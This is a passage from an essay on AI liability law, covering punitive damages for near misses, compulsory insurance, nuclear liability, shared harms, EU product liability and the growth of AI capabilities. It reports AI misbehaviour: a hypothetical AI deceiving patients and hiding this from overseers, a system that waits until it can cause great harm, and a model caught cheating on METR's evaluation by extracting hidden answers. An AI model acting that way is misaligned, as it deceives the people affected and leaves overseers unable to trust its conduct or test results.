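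The people who run an AI company would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but Weil thinks this reason is far too weak. He imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80,000 trillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion, which is more than the $50 billion the company can expect to make. The bet is bad for the world even without counting future generations. But a founder who values his own life at $10 million should regard a one-in-a-million chance of losing it as a cost of $10.

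People take care because they expect to be held liable for harm, so liability could in principle prevent a disaster that has never happened. But they have no judgment to fear if the disaster would leave no court to give one. Wildavsky's resilience would also fail in that case, because it needs survivors.

### Attackers whom no damages deter

Some people would cause a catastrophe deliberately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed them in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

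Nick Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and a large organisation, but physicists did not know this before they investigated. Suppose anyone could have made one by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would now be about 8,000 such people. Many of them would expect to die in the attack, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter them.

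Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, the world has no effective way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

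Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false. One objection is that the urn also holds protective technologies, such as vaccines and better locks, so the danger depends on the order in which protective and dangerous technologies arrive. The remedies Bostrom discusses include stronger global governance and surveillance thorough enough to catch almost any attacker in time. He acknowledges that a government with those powers could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. A classical liberal might reasonably consider such a tyranny as bad as many of the disasters those powers were meant to prevent.

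A narrower response is to deter the attacker's suppliers. Weil thinks that if Meta published a model and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. Meta has a great deal to lose, so that risk might make it test the model more thoroughly before publishing it. Ball's comparison with an electricity company is weakest here. If the law protects the developer from liability for its customers' crimes, and the criminal doesn't care about damages, liability deters nobody. But even a developer that accepted full responsibility could not pay for the harm caused by a pandemic.

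### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe. In his example, an AI system is recruiting patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough of them honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue, and the court awards them a total of $10 million in compensatory damages.

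The jury then considers whether a system that would deceive people over a drug trial might instead have waited and done something far worse. Suppose the jury finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each patient also receives a $20 million share of that amount in punitive damages. Weil's formula is D = pH, where D is the total punitive damages, p is the probability of the uninsurable catastrophe and H is its average cost.

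This makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if a near miss is practically certain. If near misses are rare, each one must cost more. As Weil explains on AXRP, the aim is to spread the liability for the catastrophe over the cases in which somebody can sue. A simplified illustration shows what this involves. Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, so that the expected harm is $100 million, and let q be the chance of a near miss that leads to a judgment. The award has to be pH/q:

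- If q is 1 in 100, the developer must pay $10 billion for a near miss.
- If q is 1 in 10,000, it must pay $1 trillion.

A few companies could pay $10 billion, but none could pay $1 trillion. When near misses are rare enough, the judgment-proof problem returns.

Weil would also take account of elasticity, which here means how much the uninsurable risk falls when a company works to prevent the smaller harm. Suppose that for every 1% by which the company reduces near misses, it reduces the chance of catastrophe by ε%. In the simplified model the right award is then

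D = εpH/q.

A company that cuts near misses by 10% saves a tenth of qD and spares the world a tenth of εpH. This award makes the two amounts equal. If ε is 0.5, the $10 billion award falls to $5 billion. If a chatbot libels somebody because of a fault unrelated to any catastrophe, ε is zero and so are the punitive damages. Weil admits that the quantities in his formula are hard to estimate, and he has asked AI safety researchers to work on them.

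#### Would courts allow it?

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a company may create a large risk without either. The constitutional guarantee of due process also limits the amount. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable, and the patients in Weil's example would receive 200 times their compensatory damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Almost everyone who would be harmed in Weil's imagined catastrophe is outside the lawsuit and has not yet been injured.

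Weil thinks courts are unlikely to make these changes. He would prefer a statute, which could drop the recklessness requirement and warn companies what they might owe. The warning might satisfy part of the constitutional objection, but a legislature cannot overrule the rest. Some people will also object to giving each patient $20 million for harm that never occurred. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

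#### Would it make companies safer?

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that juries could estimate the risk consistently, and thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk requires some estimate of its size, and that a jury at least knows how one particular system failed. He also argues that juries need not be accurate as long as their errors cancel out. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so bankruptcy limits what it pays when a jury overestimates the risk, and does nothing to correct underestimates. Unpredictable juries would therefore deter too little on average when the awards are very large.

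The proposal also depends on near misses happening, or at least on companies expecting them. The break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026 suggest that some systems give warnings. A more capable system might behave well until it could succeed in doing great harm, leaving no earlier, smaller harm to sue over. Weil accepts that such a system would require other policies.

Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For instance, a developer could train its model never to lie to patients without fixing whatever caused it to lie. The elasticity term is meant to account for this, but a jury would have to estimate it from a single failure. A company facing a $10 billion award would also have a strong incentive to hide a near miss or settle quietly with the victims. Aviation largely avoids such concealment by keeping official accident reports out of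 damages suits.

#### Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested something similar, which he called "foom liability" after a slang term for an AI that improves itself explosively. He proposed a checklist of features that might contribute to a disaster, such as the system improving itself. Damages for a harmful incident would be multiplied by a fixed factor for each feature present. If the factor were two, five features would multiply the damages by 32.

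Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. A company could then estimate its liability more easily, and nobody would have to put a probability on the end of the world. Weil objects that the factor is arbitrary, that the features count equally although some matter more, and that a jury might still have to decide whether a system was "sorta kinda self-improving". These are fair criticisms, but a rough rule that companies understand in advance may influence them more than an accurate one they can't predict. Weil would welcome a simple formula if it tracked the risk well.

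### Compulsory insurance

If the firm with $1 billion in assets had to insure against the full $10 billion of harm, an insurer would need to charge at least $100 million to cover the expected loss, or $20 million if the firm took the precaution. Spending $20 million on the precaution would then save the firm $80 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution.

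Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' capabilities became more dangerous. A developer that could not get an affordable policy from an insurer, or enough money from investors instead, could not release its model. An overconfident company would therefore need the agreement of someone more cautious before releasing a model to the public. Weil admits this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and prior regulation. The developer would still need permission, but it could ask several insurers and would not have to persuade an official.

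Such cover hardly exists at present. According to Trout, brokers expect ordinary business policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen so far, such as false statements and some copyright claims, although few of these policies mention AI. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Some companies have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source told the newspaper the figure was much lower.

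The largest risks from AI are mostly uninsured. Trout says insurance policies almost certainly exclude acts resembling war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer will pay for any one claim.

#### When insurers make companies careful

Insurance can also make companies less careful, as it seems to have done with drivers. Trout argues that insurers are most likely to improve safety when the possible harm is very large and falls on strangers. Customers already punish a company for selling them a faulty product, but strangers can't. He also thinks specialised insurers improve safety more than general ones, and that mutuals, which belong to the companies they insure, improve it most. Members of a mutual share their losses, so they have a reason to watch one another and pay for safety research together.

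He thinks that if thousands of AI companies each had to buy $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes and compete to sell cheap policies. He would instead make a few frontier developers buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not let them use subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Insurers told him that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for premiums of 6 to 10% of that amount. He expects them to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. Governments would then have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, or force insurers to form a pool.

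Trout concludes that insurers price dangers reasonably well once they have thought of them. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while the latest government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers had been closer. But insurers had not charged extra for terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion.

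A more basic problem is that an insurance premium reflects only the losses the policy covers. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening and would cost $10 trillion. Society's expected loss is $100 million, but the expected loss on a $2 billion policy is only $20,000. The premium gives the developer almost no reason to prevent the worst outcomes, unless the precautions that prevent a $2 billion disaster also help to prevent a $10 trillion one. Trout expects that they often will.

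Trout also doubts that a shortage of assets is the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents, because they believe they are in a race that will decide the future. If he is right, the insurer's inspections and conditions would matter more than its money.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has used compulsory insurance for an uninsurable risk since 1957. Electricity companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover them fully. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the law now divides the cost of an accident:

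1. The owner's private insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 covered reactors then pay up to about $158 million for each reactor, or $15 billion in total. A surcharge of 5% can bring the overall amount to about $16.3 billion.
3. Above that, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to help the victims.

The owners can spread their payments over more than six years, so victims might wait a long time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium at about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. The largest claims came from the accident at Three Mile Island, which cost the insurers about $71 million. Claims from an American accident have not yet exceeded the first layer of insurance.

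Critics call the limit a subsidy because the owners do not pay for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages. The American limit for three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims can count on the scheme's money, whereas an ordinary lawsuit might bankrupt the owner and leave them with less.

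Weil considers Price-Anderson a bad model for AI. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so the public can take over the remaining risk without much danger, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear as much of the catastrophic risk as possible. Price-Anderson also never replaced reactor licensing, so its good record is weak evidence of how insurance would work without licensing.

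### Making rivals pay

Gil Friedman would extend the second layer of the nuclear scheme to AI. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would owe a larger share, with risk judged by measures such as the computing power they used and their revenue from AI.

Suppose the firm that refused to buy the $20 million precaution has four rivals with $1 billion each. Together the rivals stand to lose $4 billion if the firm has an accident. The precaution would reduce their expected payment by 0.8% of $4 billion, or $32 million, so they would gain even if they bought it for the firm. They would also have a reason to inspect the firm's work and share their safety research. Gil Friedman hopes this would weaken the race between them, and suggests an exemption from competition law so that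 they could cooperate.

A company might take more risks if its rivals had to pay for the harm. Gil Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has lost everything. He is not sure this would be wise, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might pass to someone less careful. Sharing liability also raises the amount available for victims by less than it may appear, because a major AI disaster would probably reduce the value of every AI company at once. Five companies together could not pay $16 trillion either. Small developers might have to leave the industry because they could not afford to pay a share of the damages for a larger rival's mistakes.

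### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments usually end up helping the victims of a great disaster, whether or not they have promised to. Trout argues that they should charge for this in advance. Under his plan, a developer would pay a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size, and the government would cover the uninsurable losses. If a model had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the fee would be $100 million. The developer would pay it even without a near miss, which avoids the main weakness of Weil's punitive damages. Cover against extinction would be worthless, but the fee would still work as a tax.

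A panel of experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks. Trout proposes paying them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the panel predicted. In theory, people then earn the most by saying what they believe, provided they expect most of the others to do so. A developer has a reason to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests leaving out its answers when calculating its fee. The fees could fund safety research.

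Weil's main objection to taxing AI risk is that nobody can measure it well before harm occurs. A tax on model size would charge careful and careless developers the same. Trout's survey is meant to measure the risk better, but it can only collect experts' honest opinions, which may be wrong. Gil Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. If a single training run carried even a thousandth of that risk, a tax on the expected deaths, at $10 million a life, would be $4 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the tax would amount to a ban.

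## Can liability protect shared resources and people harmed by no single culprit?

Some harms are small enough for a company to pay for, but nobody makes it pay. The family of someone who dies in a plane crash has good reason to sue. Suppose instead that a factory's smoke does $50 of damage a year to each of 10,000 households. The damage totals $500,000 a year, and a filter would cost $100,000 a year. If a lawsuit costs $5,000, no household will bring one, so the factory has no reason to buy the filter.

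With several factories, each household would also have to prove whose smoke did the damage, and each factory could answer that the air would have been nearly as dirty without it. Other damage is to things nobody owns, such as wild animals. American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury to the plaintiff that a court can remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), members of a conservation group objected to American support for projects that threatened endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka. Members had visited these countries and hoped to return, but the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they had no definite plans to do so.

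### Bargaining and self-government

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase considered whether the people affected could settle such matters themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops, and a fence would cost less than the crops it would save. If the two can bargain at no cost, the fence will go up whether or not the rancher is liable. The rancher will pay for it if he is liable, and the farmer will pay if he isn't.

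Coase knew that bargaining usually takes time and money. The 10,000 households could buy the filter for $10 each and save $50 each, but somebody would have to get them all to agree, and each would do best by letting the others pay. Coase gave smoke as an example of a harm that affects so many people that government regulation might work better than the market.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people who share a commons sometimes manage it well without an official in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described about a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey who had been fighting over the best places to fish. In the 1970s they began to list the sites and draw lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone had a turn at the best places. Cheating was easy to detect because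 the rightful user of a site would soon arrive there. The fishers wrote these rules themselves, although they left a copy of the list with the mayor and the local police.

Ostrom also described failures, including at other Turkish fisheries. The successful groups usually knew who their members were and could easily watch one another. Companies that rely on shared software have also worked together to maintain it. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted much of the web's traffic. A handful of people, mostly volunteers, maintained it on donations of about $2,000 a year, so suing them would have been pointless. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies that relied on OpenSSL then agreed to help pay for its upkeep.

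Like the fishers, frontier AI developers are few and know one another, but they cannot easily see what their rivals are training. A bigger difference is that the fishers themselves suffered from overfishing, while most of the people a careless AI developer puts at risk would have no say in rules that the developers wrote.

### When customers make products safe

Often nobody has to sue, because customers avoid dangerous products. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, calls this the "safety loop". It works when a danger is immediate and obvious and falls on the customer, but works badly when the harm takes years to appear, is hard to measure, or falls on other people or a commons. For example, it dealt with the poisonous gases in early refrigerators but not with the CFCs that replaced them.

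Nielsen's later essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) treats safety as something a society's institutions can supply too much or too little of. An airline's deputy head of safety once told him that rear-facing seats would make flying very slightly safer, but that passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strongly the market already favours safety in aviation. The example also shows that customers get only as much safety as they will put up with, which is reasonable when they are the ones at risk.

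Some harms from AI provoke the same quick response. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which soon learned from Twitter users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this failure encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop training methods that suppress such behaviour. But he expects markets to handle many of the harms from superintelligent AI badly, for three reasons:

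- The harms will stay hidden inside the models for a long time.
- They will result from the progress of the whole field, so nobody will be able to attribute them to one company.
- The same knowledge can heal or kill, so companies will have mixed incentives. An AI company will take the credit for a new drug, but Nielsen doubts that it will take responsibility when someone uses another company's model, built on its know-how, to design something deadly.

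The first reason is partly right. Developers do find abilities in their models that they did not plan, but testers can question a model before its release and run the same model again after an accident, which gives them a better chance than doctors had with asbestos. The second reason is convincing for ideas that spread through the field, but less so when a particular company chose to release the model that did the harm. The third reason applies equally to chemicals and kitchen knives, which courts have long dealt with, though it makes fault harder to establish.

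Nielsen's account also concerns markets, and courts can do things that markets cannot, such as letting the owner of the burned barn sue over a battery they never bought. But even Weil accepts that people are unlikely to have a legal claim when someone uses AI to spread misinformation or interfere with an election.

Weil adds that safety research is a public good. Once a company publishes a way to make models safer, its rivals can use it for free, so companies do too little of this research. Liability gives a developer a reason to make its own models safe but little reason to make other companies' models safer, so Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies for safety research.

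### Who caused the harm?

An injury may have several contributors, from the model's developer to the user, as with Ball's defamatory sales agent. Tracing the harm is hardest with open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter the model on their own computers.

Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. The institute left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, but warned that further training might undo this protection. A gene therapy company might have a good reason to do that training. If somebody then stole the company's version and used it to cause an outbreak, the institute, the company and the thief would all have contributed.

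In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains how requiring victims to prove which model harmed them can reward developers for releasing models in a riskier way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what each user asked for. If a criminal uses an open-weight model for a cyberattack, there may be no such record, and the victims may never be able to prove which model it was. The developer therefore has less to fear from lawsuits if it publishes the weights. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury may decide that publishing them was careless. But a case will rarely reach a jury unless the victims have some evidence of which model the criminal used.

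He is less worried than many lawyers that nobody understands the inner workings of AI models. Courts decide whether an employer was careless without understanding the employee's brain, by looking at training, supervision and past accidents. It is harder for the victim to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim may have to show that the test would have revealed the fault.

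Courts have sometimes made causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, wrote that when an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of harm more likely, and that harm occurs, a court can infer that the carelessness caused it.

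Relaxing the rules of proof for victims also makes courts more likely to hold a company liable for an injury it had little to do with. In Hyperdimensional, Ball points to a 2025 California bill that would have let Los Angeles residents with more than $10,000 of property damage from wildfires sue oil and gas companies over climate change. The companies had sold a legal product to billions of people, and burning it warmed the climate, which may have made the fires worse. A committee rejected the bill, but Ball fears that courts could one day connect AI developers to almost any harm in a similar way.

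### Two changes to negligence law

Ramakrishnan wants judges to fill two gaps in negligence law. The first is that negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold careless accountants liable in negligence to a lender who had relied on their audit of another company. On that reasoning, if a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a stranger, the stranger may have no claim against the developer. A child whom a chatbot draws into sexual conversation may also have no claim if the child suffers severe distress but no physical injury.

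He proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. A general duty to avoid causing distress would be too broad, because OpenAI might then owe damages to users who grieved when it withdrew a model they loved. He finds some support for the narrower duty in a 2023 New York decision that let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who defrauded them. He also argues that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and should not be able to deny that responsibility later.

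Victims may also struggle to find experts to help prove carelessness, because many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers, own shares in them, or need their permission to test new models. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, a victim would have to show that the model behaved in a clearly faulty way, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The jury could then infer carelessness without expert evidence, as with *res ipsa loquitur*, and the developer could try to prove otherwise.

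Both changes would help someone seriously injured by a known model, but not the households in the smoke. Ramakrishnan doesn't think they would be enough even for AI. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that the United States urgently needs regulation before harm occurs as well. One of his reasons is that liability can discourage developers from studying their own models, a concern Ball shares.

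### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, like the old one, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault. According to Inside Privacy, the new version also covers AI and other software, and lets victims claim for psychological harm.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it applies only to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December. Only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably be late.

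Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets.
- The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
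- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* also notes that the time limit is 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear, compared with ten for other claims. Even 25 years would have been too short for many people with mesothelioma.

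The directive also spares victims much of the trouble of dividing the blame across a supply chain. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then argue about who should bear the cost. But the directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or personal data. The directive therefore does not cover someone who loses only money to a fraudulent AI agent, and it gives nobody a claim for damage to a commons.

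In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have covered other losses such as discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such losses still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

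### Racing as a shared harm

AI companies can also endanger the public by hurrying one another. Suppose two developers each believe that a new model needs six more months of testing. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but a company that waits alone may lose many, so both release early. A person injured by one of the models can sue its developer over the missing tests but can't sue the rival, which did nothing except compete. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its training methods. This helps slower companies catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. He thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to make that developer pay for the consequences.

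Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

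This argument could be right even though it is convenient for Anthropic. Any fisher at Alanya could have said much the same before the lottery began, because keeping one boat in port would not have ended the fight over the best sites. An outsider would find it very hard to sue over the change, since Anthropic had made no contract with the public. If courts accepted Ramakrishnan's view of voluntary commitments, such promises might become binding, but companies might then promise less.

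Liability can still weaken a race that no court could blame on anyone, because both developers would find an early release less attractive if they expected to pay for all the harm it caused. A company also cannot defend itself simply by saying that its rivals were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand said that a whole industry could be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

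But a company that faces a ruinous judgment may become more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that such a developer might race even faster, because a great commercial success could be its only chance of paying the damages and surviving.

### Remedies for shared harm

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Together, the 10,000 households would have a claim worth $500,000 a year, enough to interest a lawyer. American courts allow class actions only if the claims are similar enough. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a settlement for a huge class of people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures and illnesses differed so much.

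Companies can also use contracts to prevent class actions by their customers. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about a $30.22 charge for a "free" phone, and the Supreme Court enforced a clause that made them arbitrate their claim individually. Class actions are most promising where an AI product harms many people who have no contract with the company in the same way, for example by exposing their private data.

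Market-share liability helps victims who have each lost a great deal but cannot identify the culprit. Judith Sindell developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not discover which one had supplied her mother. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. If a company with 20% of the market pays 20% of every victim's damages, it pays in total for about as much harm as it caused.

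Market-share liability worked for the drug because all the companies made it to the same formula. AI models differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers protect them, so market share would be a poor measure of how much harm each one causes, and an even worse one for open-weight models, which people can download for free. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handgun makers for a similar reason, since their guns were not all alike and the companies marketed them in different ways.

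Governments can sue over damage to shared resources that nobody owns. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the federal and state governments sued as trustees for the natural resources, and Exxon agreed in 1991 to pay $900 million to settle their civil claims. A legislature could similarly let a public official sue a developer whose carelessness had weakened the security of widely used software, without requiring anyone to get permission before writing a program. The official would still have to prove who did the damage, and public choice theory gives us reason to expect that some officials would sue unpopular companies and spare well-connected ones.

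A tax on risk does not require finding a victim or a culprit. Nielsen suggests general safety taxes as one way to align the market with safety, but observes that societies have mostly dealt with shared dangers by other means. He also credits Ostrom with pointing out that hard-to-measure harms are difficult to tax. From 1990 the United States taxed CFCs at $1.37 a pound, adjusted for how much ozone each chemical could destroy. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI models, which is Weil's main objection to taxing their risk.

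## Can courts and learning keep pace with AI?

Even when a company can pay for the harm it does and its victims can prove their case, the lawsuit can take years. By the time a court rules, the company may have replaced the product several times. Critics of permissionless experimentation think this delay is more serious for AI than for earlier technologies because AI improves so quickly.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

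David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what is wrong with a technology, factories, jobs and habits depend on it. General Motors could easily have avoided lead in 1922, before anyone had measured its effects. By the time of Clair Patterson's findings in 1965, refineries and car makers had relied on it for forty years.

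Collingridge wanted many people to share decisions about new technologies, designs to stay flexible, and mistakes to do little harm and be quick to learn from. He did not conclude that governments should ban new technologies until someone proves them safe. His approach is close to Wildavsky's trial and error, except that Collingridge would avoid technologies whose design makes errors hard to correct. By this standard, it is fairly safe to experiment with an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can change it for every customer overnight, but not with a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

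A related difficulty is that law changes more slowly than technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the law professor Gary Marchant found that every branch of government is slow. Legislatures are often gridlocked, regulators rarely update their rules, and courts move very slowly. As a result, some new problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none. Marchant meant this argument to apply to both regulators and courts, though advocates of liability tend to quote it against regulators and advocates of regulation against courts.

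### Four delays

Feedback can be slow at four points:

- Harm takes time to show. A chatbot's libel may come to light within hours, but if students who rely on chatbots learn to write less well, it might take years for anyone to be sure.
- Someone has to find the cause. After the Elba crash, this took engineers about five months, and the third Comet crashed while they were looking.
- A court has to rule. An American federal civil case that goes to trial usually takes about three years, and an appeal takes longer.
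- Companies have to change what they do. Britain's new rule on fatigue tests came two and a half years after Elba.

These delays can overlap, so learning from an accident does not always have to wait for a court. The airline flying the Comet grounded it as soon as news of the crash off Elba arrived, long before any court could have awarded damages. Victims, however, usually wait longer for compensation when courts are slow.

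Suppose an AI agent that can do one-hour programming tasks defrauds someone, who sues that day and wins three years later. If the length of task that the best AI can do doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a delay of T months.

| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
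| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | 33,000 times |

At the four-month pace, nine doublings pass before the judgment, and the best agents can then do tasks that would take a person 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. At the seven-month pace, about five doublings pass, and the agents can do tasks that would take a person 35 hours, or most of a working week. Small errors in the doubling time therefore make a large difference over three years, and the last row is a reason to be wary of extrapolating further.

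### How fast is AI improving?

Both doubling times come from the work of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a large set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Their curve has roughly the form

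p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that H had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In January METR (2026) recalculated its figures with more tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, a rate at which the horizon would double twelve times during a three-year lawsuit. In May the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, doubles every 4.2 months.

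METR warns that these numbers have several limits. The last model added to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. It also says the experts came to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so a professional who already knew the project might finish much sooner. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A computer can mark the answers, and models do worse on messier work.

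Models may also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

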